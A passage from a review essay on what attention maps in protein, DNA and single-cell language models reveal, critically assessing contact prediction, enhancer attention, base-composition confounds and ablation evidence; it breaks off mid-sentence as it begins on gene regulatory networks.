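### Why would a model attend between residues in contact?

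A masked language model receives no structures, but sequences can carry evidence of contacts because when one residue in a contact mutates, the other often changes to compensate. In the earlier example, if a negatively charged residue replaced the lysine at position 30, it would repel the glutamate at position 85. A mutation at position 85 could then restore the bond.

Suppose half the proteins in a family have lysine at position 30 and half have glutamate, and that in 90% of them position 85 has the other of the two. When predicting the residue at position 30, a model that ignores position 85 can at best give each option a probability of 0.5. Its training loss, the average of −ln(probability of the right answer), is then 0.69. A model that uses position 85 can lower the loss to 0.33. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so a head that attends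 from 30 to 85 helps the model make this prediction.

Biologists used correlated substitutions to predict contacts long before transformers existed. They align the sequences of a protein family and fit a Potts model, which gives each sequence x the probability

$$P(x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

Here h_i describes which amino acids position i favours, and W_ij is a 20 × 20 table of numbers, called couplings, for positions i and j. Fitting all pairs together helps separate direct from indirect correlations. If residue 30 touches 85 and 85 touches 120, then 30 and 120 may be correlated without touching, and the two direct couplings can account for that correlation.

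Potts models and protein language models have closely related training tasks (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*). Gremlin, a standard program for fitting Potts models, trains them to predict one position at a time from the rest of an aligned sequence. A protein language model predicts several masked positions at once, in unaligned sequences from every family. *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (2022) introduces a simplified attention layer that becomes a Potts model in a certain limit. It is therefore reasonable to expect couplings to appear in attention, but a deep network could also store them elsewhere.

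### Attention and known structures

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, made the first extensive comparison. They ran five protein models on 5,000 sequences and counted only attention weights above 0.3. For each head, they calculated the share of these strong weights that linked residues in contact, counting only contacts between residues at least six positions apart in the chain. They left out attention to special tokens and ignored heads with fewer than 100 strong weights. They also calculated the share of strong weights that pointed to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules.

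| Model | Layers × heads | Training sequences | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 12 × 12 | 31 million | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| ProtAlbert | 12 × 64 | 216 million | 55.7% | over 50% |
| ProtBert | 30 × 16 | 216 million | 58.5% | 50.7% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 30 × 16 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| ProtXLNet | 30 × 16 | 216 million | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Background rate | | | 1.3% | 4.8% |

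The 63% that Bulloni and colleagues give for protein models is thus the result for the best of 480 heads in the best of five models. *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* applies the same measure to 15,008 proteins and reports 95.8% for the best head of ESM2-3B, the 3-billion-parameter version of the newer ESM-2.

Chance does not explain these results. Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and compared each model with a version whose weights they had shuffled. They also tried an untrained network and one trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced any attention weight above 0.3. A remaining weakness is that the 1.3% background rate covers all pairs of residues. Contacts are more common between residues 10 positions apart than 200 apart, so a head that merely favoured nearby positions would also beat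 the background rate, though it could hardly reach 63%.

The contact-aligned heads were in the deepest layers. Vig and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict contacts from each layer of TapeBert. Classifiers that used attention weights succeeded only in the last one or two layers, while those that used the token vectors improved gradually over many layers. Much of the information about contacts is therefore in the residual stream before it appears in the attention maps.

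The results for function are harder to interpret. TapeBert's specialized head for chemically modified sites, the sixth in layer 11, puts 64% of its strong attention on those sites but also 49% on binding sites. The paper's table of amino acids shows that the same head puts 83.2% of its attention on cysteine, which makes up only 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often bind metal ions and form bonds with one another, so a head that just attends to cysteines could score high on both kinds of site. A better test would check whether the head distinguishes modified cysteines from unmodified ones.

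Vig and colleagues considered whether heads had merely memorised certain amino acids. They found that amino acids that often replace each other in evolution tend to receive attention from the same heads. The correlation between this similarity in attention and a standard table of substitutions was 0.73 for TapeBert and −0.02 after shuffling. This suggests that the pattern across all heads reflects the amino acids' properties, but it does not show what any particular head responds to.

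Vig and colleagues call their analyses "purely associative" and say that they do not try to explain the models' predictions. Readers can easily miss this distinction. In their review for biologists, *Transformer-based deep learning for predicting protein properties in the life sciences* (2023), Chandra, Tünnermann and colleagues write that attention gives "an importance weight to each input token for the prediction task at hand", but caution that analysing attention does not necessarily identify the important features. *Explainability in transformer-based models* repeats an example from Vig and colleagues in which a head attends to residue 27 of an HIV enzyme, where inhibitor drugs bind, but no one tested whether a prediction depended on that attention.

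### From attention maps to predicted contacts

A high share of strong weights on contacts does not mean that a head finds most of the contacts. It could have strong weights for only a few pairs per protein. Rao and colleagues set a harder test by using the maps to predict contacts in every protein, with a method that has four steps:

1. Run the protein through the model once and collect the maps of all heads. ESM-1b has 33 layers of 20 heads, so this gives 660 maps.
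2. Add each map to its mirror image, because a contact has no direction but attention does.
3. Correct each map for its row and column averages.
4. Combine the 660 values for each pair of residues in a logistic regression, which outputs the probability of a contact.

The correction in the third step removes scores that are high only because a residue gives or receives a lot of attention everywhere:

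$$m'_{ij}=m_{ij}-\frac{r_i\,c_j}{t}$$

Here m_ij is the score for residues i and j, r_i is the sum of row i, c_j is the sum of column j and t is the sum of the whole map. If row 30 adds up to 2, column 85 to 6 and the map to 600, the expected score for the pair is 2 × 6 / 600 = 0.02. The correction then lowers a score of 0.10 to 0.08. A bright column, such as one from a head that favours certain amino acids, raises the expected score for every pair in it, so the correction mostly removes it.

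The regression includes a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful heads to zero. When Rao and colleagues trained it on 20 proteins with known structures, 102 of the 660 heads kept nonzero coefficients. One head had a strongly positive coefficient for contacts between residues fewer than six positions apart and a strongly negative one for contacts between residues far apart in the sequence.

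They then tested the method on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein of L residues, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among residues at least 24 positions apart and counted how many were contacts. This measure is called long-range precision.

| Method | Long-range precision |
|---|---|
| TAPE transformer, regression over heads | 14.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD, regression over heads | 45.0% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 38.1% |
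| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten best heads | 49.4% |
| ESM-1b, regression over heads | 53.3% |
| Gremlin, with ESM-1b's training sequences | 43.1% |
| Gremlin, with larger alignments | 52.2% |

The TAPE transformer is the model that Vig and colleagues call TapeBert. Its best head put 45% of its strong attention on contacts, yet all its heads together reached a long-range precision of only 14.0%. Even for contacts 6 to 11 positions apart, the precision of the top L/5 predictions was 16.4%. The two studies used different proteins, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A head can score well on Vig and colleagues' measure with few strong weights, as long as those weights fall on contacts.

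Rao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the regression doesn't supply the contacts itself, even though it learns from known structures. A regression trained on a single protein still reached 50.6%, though the result varied a lot with the choice of protein. When they replaced the structures with contacts that Gremlin had predicted from sequences alone, the regression reached 51.3%. Finding the right heads therefore requires some independent indication of where the contacts are, but not measured structures.

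Most of the method's false contacts lay within a few positions of a true one, and some may be real. One protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted contacts linked one chain to the other, so they were absent from the structure of the single chain. A mismatch between a map and a structure can therefore come from the choice of structure used for comparison.

The contact signal is concentrated in a few heads. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues found most of it in 6 of ProtBert-BFD's 480 heads. Thorstenson also writes that Rao and colleagues' plain average of ten heads outperformed their regression. Rao and colleagues' results show this for every transformer they tested except ESM-1b, where the average scored 49.4% and the regression 53.3%.

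### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed a way to predict contacts without looking inside the model. Their categorical Jacobian changes the input and records what happens to the output:

1. Run the original protein through the model and record its logits, the scores that it gives each of the 20 amino acids at each position before converting them to probabilities.
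2. Replace the first residue with each of the 19 other amino acids in turn. Run the model on each altered sequence and subtract the original logits from the new ones.
3. Do the same for every other residue. The result is a table J[i, a, j, b] of how much the score for amino acid b at position j changes when amino acid a replaces the residue at position i.
4. Subtract the averages from the table, and average the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i.
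5. Reduce the 400 numbers for each pair of positions to one by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
6. Correct the resulting map for its row and column averages, as with the attention maps.

For a protein of 300 residues, the procedure requires 5,701 runs of the model and produces a table of 36 million numbers. The same procedure recovers a Potts model's couplings exactly, so researchers can compare Potts models and protein language models directly. Zhang and colleagues also tried making small changes to the numbers that encode each residue, which is the kind of change a gradient measures, but these barely affected ESM-2's output. Full substitutions gave the most accurate contacts.

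On 1,431 proteins, the Jacobian of ESM2-3B predicted long-range contacts with an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a linear model fitted to aligned sequences. The attention-map regression that comes with ESM-2 reached 0.87, but unlike the Jacobian, it was trained on known structures.

The Jacobian is computed by changing the input, so it directly tests whether the model's output at one position depends on the residue at another. Contact precision tests this only indirectly. If the model's output at position 85 depends on residue 120, a high Jacobian score for that pair is correct even if the two residues never touch.

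Zhang and colleagues also investigated what a contact prediction depends on, using the regression over attention maps for speed. They masked a whole protein except for two segments of 11 residues that are in contact, then gradually revealed the residues on the outer side of each segment. For segments with centres 50 to 100 residues apart, half of the contacts were recovered once 22 residues on each side were visible. Revealing neighbouring residues was about 2.5 times as effective as revealing the same number at random.

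The change was often sudden. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 missed the contact between two helices about 200 residues apart when 13 neighbouring residues were visible on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up pairs of familiar sequence motifs instead of working out how the chain folds. They estimate that storing the couplings for the contacts of 20,000 protein families would take about 4 billion numbers, roughly the parameter count at which ESM-2 models stop improving much. They cannot rule out that the model also recognises whole folds.

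Further support comes from the shortened versions of proteins that cells sometimes produce. One version of human myoglobin lacks two helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, gave the remaining part almost the same shape as in the full protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 angstroms. That shape exposes water-repelling residues that the missing helices would have covered, so the real molecule probably does not fold that way. AlphaFold2, which works from aligned sequences, made the same prediction. Nobody has measured the structures of these shortened proteins in the laboratory, but the example shows why a contact the model learned from a protein family is weak evidence about an unusual member of that family.

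### Do a few selected heads find contacts better?

Thorstenson asked whether the Jacobian's thousands of runs are necessary. His alternative ranks a model's heads by how well they find contacts in ten proteins with known structures, then averages the corrected maps of the ten best heads. Each new protein needs one run. The method took a median of 0.05 seconds per protein on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, compared with 30 seconds for the Jacobian.

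He took more care than earlier researchers to exclude proteins that the models might have encountered in training. From 553 structures published after ESM-2's training data, he removed every protein with a close match in a large sequence database, which left 56. Of these, 39 were long enough for the test. He used 10 to select heads and 29 to compare the methods on ESM-2:

| Method | Uses known structures | Long-range precision |
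|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | No | 0.163 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30% of layers | No | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | No | 0.369 |
| Best single head | Yes | 0.396 |
| Regression over heads | Yes | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten best heads | Yes | 0.459 |

The ten selected heads beat the Jacobian by 9 percentage points. They also beat it by 6 to 9 points on ESM2-3B, ESM-1b and the encoder-decoder model ProtT5-XL. All four comparisons use the same 29 proteins, so they are not independent.

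The advantage comes from choosing the heads. The correction for row and column averages changed the precision by less than half a point. Without known structures, the Jacobian does better than either average of attention maps, and the average over all heads, which many papers display, is the worst method in the table. However, choosing the heads requires very little data. In a separate test, rankings based on three proteins selected nearly the same ten heads as a ranking based on 50.

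Averaging ten heads helps because different heads do best on different proteins. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the best head overall ranked first for only 45% of proteins, although it was in the top three for 93%. In AMPLIFY, another protein model, one head ranked first for 70% of proteins, and averaging 20 heads gave a precision about 7 points lower than averaging three. The number of heads that works for one model may therefore not suit another.

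Both methods did much worse on the screened proteins than on 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The average of ten heads fell from 0.762 to 0.459, and the Jacobian from 0.733 to 0.369. Thorstenson treats these drops of 30 and 36 points as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, since the new proteins may also be harder. He also measured distances between beta carbons in the older benchmark and between alpha carbons in the new one, which changes which pairs count as contacts. The screening removed similar sequences but not similar folds, so even the lower scores may be somewhat too high.

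The signal almost vanished in two causal models, ProGen2-xlarge and ProGen2-large. In ProGen2-xlarge, the best head had a precision of 0.193 on the older benchmark, and the average of ten heads had 0.112. A version of the Jacobian that measures changes in the last layer's vectors reached only 0.056. This may be because a causal model cannot attend to later residues, although attention in one direction could in principle still mark a contact. The cause remains uncertain because the two models belong to one family and differ from the others in their training data. Results for ESM-2 may therefore not apply to the causal models that biologists use to design proteins.

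These studies make the claim that attention contains information about contacts one of the best-supported claims about attention in biology. It holds for several masked models and for proteins unlike those in the training data, provided that researchers have a way to find the right heads. Thorstenson goes beyond this claim when he suggests that the Jacobian merely reconstructs what the model already represents in its attention. Finding more contacts makes the attention average a better contact predictor, but it doesn't show that the average better explains what the output depends on.

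### What happens when researchers switch parts of a model off?

Switching off a head whose map matches the contacts (ablation) can test whether that head contributes to the prediction, but the contact studies did not do this. Rao and colleagues use the word "ablations" for restrictions on the regression, which leave the protein model unchanged.

Thorstenson reports a test on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 in which he replaced the residual stream at every position in one layer with an average vector, then calculated the altered model's categorical Jacobian. The Jacobian's contact precision fell from 0.733 to 0.680 when he did this in layer 32, to 0.659 in layer 24 and to 0.605 in layer 16. He concludes that the model builds up information about contacts over many layers and that the contact heads near the top use the results of earlier layers. This fits Vig and colleagues' finding that token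 vectors gain such information gradually.

However, the numbers do not fit the description. All information about the sequence reaches later layers through the residual stream. If the procedure had replaced this stream with the same average vector at every position, no substitution in the input could have changed the output, and the Jacobian would have been all zeros. The precision was 0.6 or more, so the actual procedure must have left much of the information in place. Even if the result is sound, it concerns whole layers and does not show whether the model uses its contact heads to predict masked residues.

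*Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traced a much simpler prediction to particular heads. Cells begin almost every protein with methionine, though they often remove it later. With the first residue masked, ESM2-8M, the smallest ESM-2 model, predicted methionine for most inputs, including shuffled proteins, random strings, and most of 500 natural sequences that begin with a different residue.

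To find the source, they set the output of each attention layer and feed-forward block to zero at the masked position. Only the attention in the sixth (final) layer was essential, and without it the model stopped predicting methionine for 91% of sequences. Within that layer, removing head 8 stopped the prediction for about 65% of sequences, while the other heads had little effect. Head 8 attends almost entirely to the start token, and blocking that attention had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head. This start token supplies a signal that raises the score for methionine, whereas start tokens often act as attention sinks with little content.

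A map of head 8 would show the large weight on the start token but not what information the head takes from it. Vig and colleagues excluded special tokens from their analysis, so it would not have shown even the weight. Excluding these tokens makes sense when searching for contacts, but for this prediction it would remove the most important connection.

The experiment also shows why the effects of single heads can be misleading. Jedryszek and Crook restored individual heads to a model that no longer predicted methionine. Head 8 of the first layer recovered the prediction in 50% of sequences, and head 8 of the last layer in 5%. Adding their separate outputs recovered it in 15%, but letting the first-layer head's output pass through the network to the last-layer head recovered it in 100%. The first-layer head helps to form the query that makes the last-layer head attend to the start token.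 An explanation based on either head's attention map alone would leave out this interaction.

The methionine signal competes with others. When Jedryszek and Crook placed a growing chain of alanines after the masked position, the score for methionine stayed about the same while the score for alanine rose, overtaking it after nine or ten residues. A stripped-down model with only the parts needed for methionine also predicted it at 41% of the tested positions inside proteins, while the full model predicted it at none of them. The full model gets those positions right because other signals outweigh the one for methionine.

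This is good evidence for a dependence claim and against the obvious biological interpretation. The model confidently predicts a default for the first position, almost regardless of the protein, so it fails on the sequences for which a biologist would most need a prediction. ESM2-8M is tiny, though, and its best attention head finds long-range contacts with a precision of only 0.249 on the older benchmark. Larger models may handle both the first residue and more complex predictions differently.

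### Explaining a particular functional prediction

Biologists usually want a model to predict something about function, such as whether a mutation is harmful or how strongly a protein binds a drug. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, review mixed results for using attention to explain such predictions. Kannan and colleagues used attention between the active site and distant residues to find places where binding affects an enzyme from afar. But Karimi and colleagues found attention scores inadequate for interpreting predictions of drug-protein binding strength.

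Suppose a patient has a mutation that replaces the glutamate at position 85 with lysine. A common way to score a mutation is to mask the position and take the logarithm of the ratio of the new residue's probability to the old one's. If the model gives glutamate 0.60 and lysine 0.02, the score is ln(0.02/0.60) = −3.4, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Suppose also that a contact head attends strongly from position 85 to the lysine at position 30. This attention doesn't establish that the model gave a low score because the mutation would put two positive charges next to each other.

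But the score might be low only because nearly all related proteins have glutamate at position 85, whatever they have at position 30. The map would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher could change position 30 to glutamate and score the mutation again. If the charges explain the score, it should now be much higher, perhaps −0.4. If it stays near −3.4, the explanation is wrong. The full categorical Jacobian contains much the same information in its entry for glutamate at position 30 and lysine at position 85, but the contact map derived from it loses that information because it combines all 400 entries for the pair and discards their signs.

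Even a positive result would not show that the contact head carried the information. To test that, the researcher would have to block the head's attention between the two positions and see whether changing residue 30 still affects the score. As a comparison, they could block equally strong attention in other heads of the same layer. If blocking the contact head made no difference, another head might have carried the information instead, so the test should also block the contact heads as a group.

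Many functional predictors pass the protein model's final vectors to a separate classifier trained on laboratory or clinical data. If the protein model stays fixed, its attention maps are the same whatever the classifier predicts, so an explanation of the prediction has to include the classifier. This is a growing concern in genetics. Of the 174 tools for judging mutations that Bulloni and colleagues reviewed, 61 use representations from deep-learning models.

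## What do attention maps reveal in DNA models?

Researchers can check a protein model's attention against thousands of measured structures, but they have no comparable reference for DNA models. For most of the genome, nobody knows which bases matter in which cells. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers silence one stretch of DNA at a time and measure the effect on nearby genes.

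### Why are the maps harder to read?

The input sequences are very long because an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity, can lie tens of thousands of bases from the gene. Enformer, a model that predicts gene activity, takes in 196,608 bases at once. With one token per base, the map of a single head would contain about 39 billion weights. Before applying attention, Enformer uses convolutional layers to compress every 128 bases into one vector, which leaves 1,536 tokens and about 2.4 million weights per head. Each weight therefore links two blocks of 128 bases rather than two individual bases.

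DNA-binding proteins recognise motifs much shorter than such a block, often only six to twelve bases long, and they tolerate variation at some positions. If all four bases are equally common, any particular six-base string occurs by chance about 48 times in Enformer's input. Most chance matches probably do nothing in the cell, so even a map that highlights a motif precisely may be highlighting an inactive copy.

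DNABERT's tokens are overlapping windows of six bases. Almost every base belongs to six tokens, so a head that responds to a single base may highlight a stretch of 11. During training, DNABERT predicts six consecutive hidden tokens at a time, but the visible tokens on either side share bases with them. *Distinguishing word identity and sequence context in DNA language models* points out that only the central base is completely hidden. A head can recover the other ten by attending to the nearest visible tokens, so strong attention between neighbours may reflect how the input is split into tokens and have no biological meaning.

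DNABERT-2 splits DNA into tokens that do not overlap and that, according to *TExCNN*, average about four bases. But changing one base can shift the token boundaries, so the attention maps before and after a mutation may have different rows and columns, which makes them hard to compare.

Some leading DNA models have no attention maps. HyenaDNA uses long convolutions, and *The DNA dialect* (Veiner and Supek, 2026) lists Caduceus as a state-space model, which passes information along the sequence through a running summary. The paper lists Evo 2, which reads up to a million bases, as a hybrid. A hybrid may include a few attention layers, but their maps don't show the information that the other layers carry between positions.

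### DNABERT's highlighted regions

DNABERT's developers published attention maps around promoters (the DNA where the cell begins copying a gene), splice sites and the DNA motifs that proteins bind. Reviewers have repeated the result in broad terms. For example, *Large language models and their applications in bioinformatics* describes the attention as "highlighting crucial regions in DNA sequences".

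A peak over a known motif supports only the information claim, and only if it is higher than the peaks over comparable DNA without the motif, so the choice of comparison matters. If every promoter in a dataset is aligned at the start of its gene, a head can learn to attend to that position whatever the sequence. Shuffling the bases would expose this, because the peak would stay in place. A head might also give more weight to A and T, and so highlight both the motif TATAAT and ATATTA, which has the same composition. Scrambling only the motif would reveal this, because the peak would remain.

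### Does Enformer attend to enhancers?

In *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained Enformer on 5,313 sets of measurements from human cells and tissues. Enformer can use sequence up to 100,000 bases from a gene's start, compared with 20,000 for its convolutional predecessor, Basenji2. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was 0.85 for Enformer and 0.81 for Basenji2, and the researchers estimate that repeated experiments correlate at 0.94. Accuracy dropped substantially when they trained versions of Enformer whose attention reached no further than Basenji2 does. The model therefore benefits from distant sequence, but this does not show that any particular attention peak matters.

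To find out whether Enformer uses real enhancers, they turned to two studies that had silenced more than 10,000 candidates in K562 cells, a line of leukemia cells. The method, CRISPR interference, blocks a stretch of DNA without cutting it. Candidates that changed a gene's activity counted as validated enhancers of that gene. Avsec and colleagues then tested how well three scores separated the validated pairs from the rest:

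| Score | Calculation for one enhancer and one gene | Specific to K562 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Average the maps of all heads and layers, then add up the weights from the gene's start to the 2,000 bases around the enhancer | No |
| Gradient × input | Add up the absolute gradients of the gene's predicted activity over the same 2,000 bases | Yes |
| *In silico* mutagenesis | Replace the 2,000 bases with random sequence and take the absolute change in predicted activity | Yes |

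They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking's area is about equal to the share of true pairs, roughly 0.09 in one study and 0.20 in the other. The paper charts the areas and describes their order, but its text doesn't give their values. Enformer's scores beat random scores and Basenji2's at almost all distances. They were comparable to the ABC score, a leading method that needs laboratory measurements as input. Scores specific to K562 did better than scores that were not.

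Enformer computes one set of attention weights for all its outputs, so the weights cannot be specific to K562. The paper's heading "Enformer attends to cell-type-specific enhancers" therefore overstates what the weights can show.

The test supports the claim that attention contains information about enhancers, and its controls are fairly good. The rejected candidates also carried biochemical signs of being enhancers, so recognising enhancer-like DNA was not enough to score well. Comparing pairs at similar distances also matters, because nearby candidates are more likely to be real and Enformer adds a learned preference for certain distances to its attention scores. Avsec and colleagues describe no comparison with an untrained network or with individual heads. In proteins, averaging all heads was the worst way to find contacts, so the average used here may understate the information in some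 of Enformer's heads.

The mutagenesis score directly tests whether the prediction depends on a sequence, while the biological evidence comes entirely from the CRISPR experiments. But ranking candidate enhancers by this score ignores the size of the effects. If replacing a real enhancer lowers the prediction by 2% and replacing a false one lowers it by 1%, the ranking is perfect even though the model nearly ignores both. Current models may in fact come close to ignoring enhancers. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (2023) concludes that such models "mostly ignore distal enhancers", although it recommends Enformer for studying mutations in promoters.

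Avsec and colleagues also used attention to study the boundaries between topologically associating domains, which are regions of a chromosome where the folded DNA mostly touches other DNA in the same region. They compared 1,500 sequences centred on a boundary with 1,500 not centred on any particular feature. Enformer's attention weights were higher at the boundaries and lower for DNA on the far side of them, and both differences were statistically significant. This is again an information claim, but the control is weaker because the comparison sequences were not matched for base composition or nearby genes. The researchers infer that the model has learned how boundaries block the influence of enhancers. They could test this by deleting a boundary from the input and checking whether an enhancer on one side gains influence over a gene on the other.

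### How much can base composition explain?

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, asked whether DNA models have learned the rules of a well-understood promoter. Many promoters in the bacterium *E. coli* contain the motifs TTGACA and TATAAT, separated by about 17 bases. Two additions can offset a mutation that weakens TATAAT. One is the UP element, an AT-rich stretch that works only upstream of TTGACA.

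The 650 test sequences include broken promoters, repaired ones with the additions in the right place, and scrambled ones with the same bases but the UP element in the wrong place. A model that has learned the rules should give the repaired promoters a higher likelihood than the broken or scrambled ones. The table shows how often each model did so; chance is 0.50.

| Model | Training data | Repaired above broken | Repaired above scrambled |
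|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | Human | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo2-1B | Many species | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500 million parameters | Human | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | Human | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | Human | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Hand-written scoring rules | None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| The same rules without positions | None | 0.63 | 0.56 |

No model recognised the correct position. Only HyenaDNA scored repaired promoters higher than broken ones by a statistically significant margin, and scoring rules that ignore position did equally well.

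Cheng and Zhang attribute the models' apparent successes to base composition. They tested three of the models by raising the share of A and T in the background from 30% to 80% while keeping the motifs fixed. Likelihood rose with AT content in all three (correlations of 0.78 for HyenaDNA, 0.87 for Caduceus and 0.96 for Evo2-1B). For HyenaDNA, the log-likelihood rose by 21 units, whereas moving the UP element to the wrong place lowered it by only 0.46.

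The same three models also did not favor the required spacing. Their likelihoods peaked at 14 bases for HyenaDNA, 15 for Evo2-1B and 20 for Caduceus. HyenaDNA's average was only 0.48 units higher at 14 bases than at 17, while the standard deviation across sequences was more than 4. With 50 sequences per spacing, this small difference looks more like no preference than a preference for the wrong distance.

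The test is less damning than Cheng and Zhang suggest, for two reasons. First, four of the five models learned from human DNA, so there was little reason to expect them to know the rules of bacterial promoters. (Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model, but Veiner and Supek list it among those trained on the human genome.) The failure of the fifth model, Evo2-1B, is stronger evidence. Second, likelihood also measures how predictable a sequence is, which is different from how well it works as a promoter. When the background goes from 50% to 80% A and T, its 88 bases become easier to guess. A model that only adjusted to this change in composition would gain about 17 units, compared with the 23 that HyenaDNA gained.

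Cheng and Zhang's results show why a highlighted AT-rich motif is weak evidence that a model has learned regulatory logic, although they did not examine attention, and HyenaDNA and Caduceus have no attention weights. In DNA that is 80% A and T, TATAAT occurs by chance about once every 244 bases, compared with once every 4,096 when all bases are equally common. A head that responds only to AT-rich DNA would highlight all of these copies as well as the real promoter. As controls for an attention map, a researcher could use the same manipulations, moving the motif, changing its spacing or reversing its strand, and check whether attention changes when the edit would affect promoter function.

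### Can a model's design make its attention meaningful?

Some researchers have tried to design models whose attention weights have a biological interpretation. In *Central Dogma Transformer*, Ota (2026) arranged a model's layers to follow the flow of genetic information from DNA to RNA to protein. In the DNA-to-RNA layer, each gene supplies a query, and 896 blocks of DNA around an enhancer supply the keys and values. Each weight therefore links a gene to a block of DNA, and Ota proposes reading it as a possible regulatory relationship.

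This design ensures that the layer passes information only from DNA to genes. Regulatory DNA won't necessarily receive large weights, because the training rewards only accurate predictions of how silencing an enhancer changes a gene's activity. The prediction doesn't have to go through this layer, since the final stage also receives the DNA vectors directly.

The layer learned almost nothing specific to individual genes. The model's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.503, but the DNA-to-RNA maps of different genes were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.99. The weights were also close to uniform, so every gene received roughly the average of all the DNA vectors. To make a pattern visible in a figure, Ota sharpened the weights with a setting that turns a 10% difference between two weights into a 37% difference. Ota attributes the uniformity to the genes' fixed input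 vectors and to a DNA window that was not centred on the gene.

Ota also reports that the attention peaks lay an average of 30,000 bases from the enhancer, with 82% within 50,000, and notes that enhancers and promoters are typically this far apart. But the window extends only about 57,000 bases to each side, so peaks placed at random would lie about 29,000 bases away on average, with 87% within 50,000. The distances are therefore not evidence that the layer learned anything about regulation.

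Attention and gradients mostly picked out different DNA. The 20 highest-ranked blocks from each method had an average of 2.2 in common, compared with about 0.45 expected by chance. Ota examined the enhancer with the strongest effect, which acts on the gene FNDC5 from 726,000 bases away. The gradient peaked at a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, and separate measurements showed that the enhancer and the gene touch. This fits a loop anchored at that site but, as Ota acknowledges, does not show that the site causes the contact. The attention peak, over 100,000 bases from the gradient peak, also fell on a CTCF site. Because this is one example and both peaks fell on such sites, it does little to show which method is better.

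The second version, *Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026), gives a stronger result. It replaces the fixed gene vectors with measurements from individual cells. For 28 genes, the 10% of DNA blocks with the most attention contained CTCF sites 7.67 times as often as random blocks did (the maximum possible is 10). This is good evidence that the weights carry information about CTCF sites.

It is much weaker evidence that the model learned about them from the silencing experiments. The DNA vectors come from Enformer, whose training data include 2,131 sets of measurements of where proteins bind to DNA. Ota argues that later layers transform these vectors substantially before the DNA-to-RNA layer uses them. But Ota reports no comparison with an untrained version of those layers, which would show how much of the enrichment came from Enformer. The attention also became almost uniform again when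 Ota trained the model on 9,335 genes instead of 2,361.

The second model also did poorly on the most direct test of whether it had learned gene regulation. Setting a gene's activity to zero in the input produced predicted changes that barely correlated with the measured ones (about 0.07). Ota considers a complete loss of activity too unlike the training data and prefers gradients. The genes with the largest gradients tended to be those that changed most in the experiments, with an average correlation of 0.82. But how much a gene influences other genes is different from how much its own activity changes, as Ota notes, so this agreement cannot replace a successful prediction of a knockdown's effects.

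*AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) used attention weights during training to choose which bases to hide from a classifier that tells human from worm DNA in sequences of 200 bases. The method hides the bases with the lowest weights in each sequence and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes. With 10% of the bases hidden, accuracy was 96.73%, compared with 95.88% when the hidden bases were chosen at random and 95.83% when none were hidden.

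AttnGen's weights cannot mark a motif because they depend only on whether each base is A, C, G or T. The method averages the 128 numbers that encode each base and applies softmax across the sequence. Those numbers are the same for every A, so every A in a sequence receives the same weight, whether or not it belongs to a binding site. Training never adjusts the weights directly to reflect importance, because the method uses them only to choose which bases to hide. The small gain over random hiding comes from runs with a single random seed and may result from hiding mostly one kind of base.

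Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi ran a removal test with the bases ranked by gradient. Removing the top ten lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 82.4%, which suggests that the classifier depends on the bases with large gradients. They did not repeat the test with the bases ranked by attention.

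## Do attention maps in single-cell models show which genes regulate which?

In models of single cells, each token is a gene, so an attention map is a table of gene pairs. Biologists have long wanted such a table because genes control one another. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA near other genes and raise or lower those genes' activity. These links form a gene regulatory network. A large attention weight between a transcription factor and another gene looks like a link in this network. But two genes can also be active in the same cells because a third gene controls both, and a model that predicts missing values can use that association just as well as a regulatory link.

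### From a cell to a table of gene pairs

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA molecules of each gene in a cell. *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Geneformer, a model trained on about 30 million human cells. Geneformer receives only a list of genes, sorted by each gene's activity in the cell divided by its usual activity across the training cells. A gene with 50 RNA copies, against a usual 100, scores 0.5, so it ranks below a transcription factor with 4 copies against a usual 1, which scores 4. In training, 15% of the genes in each list were hidden, and Geneformer learned to predict them. scGPT, trained on about 33 million cells, keeps more of the measurement because each of its tokens combines a vector for the gene with a vector for how active it is.

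To get a network, researchers average the maps. The score for genes g and t in one layer is

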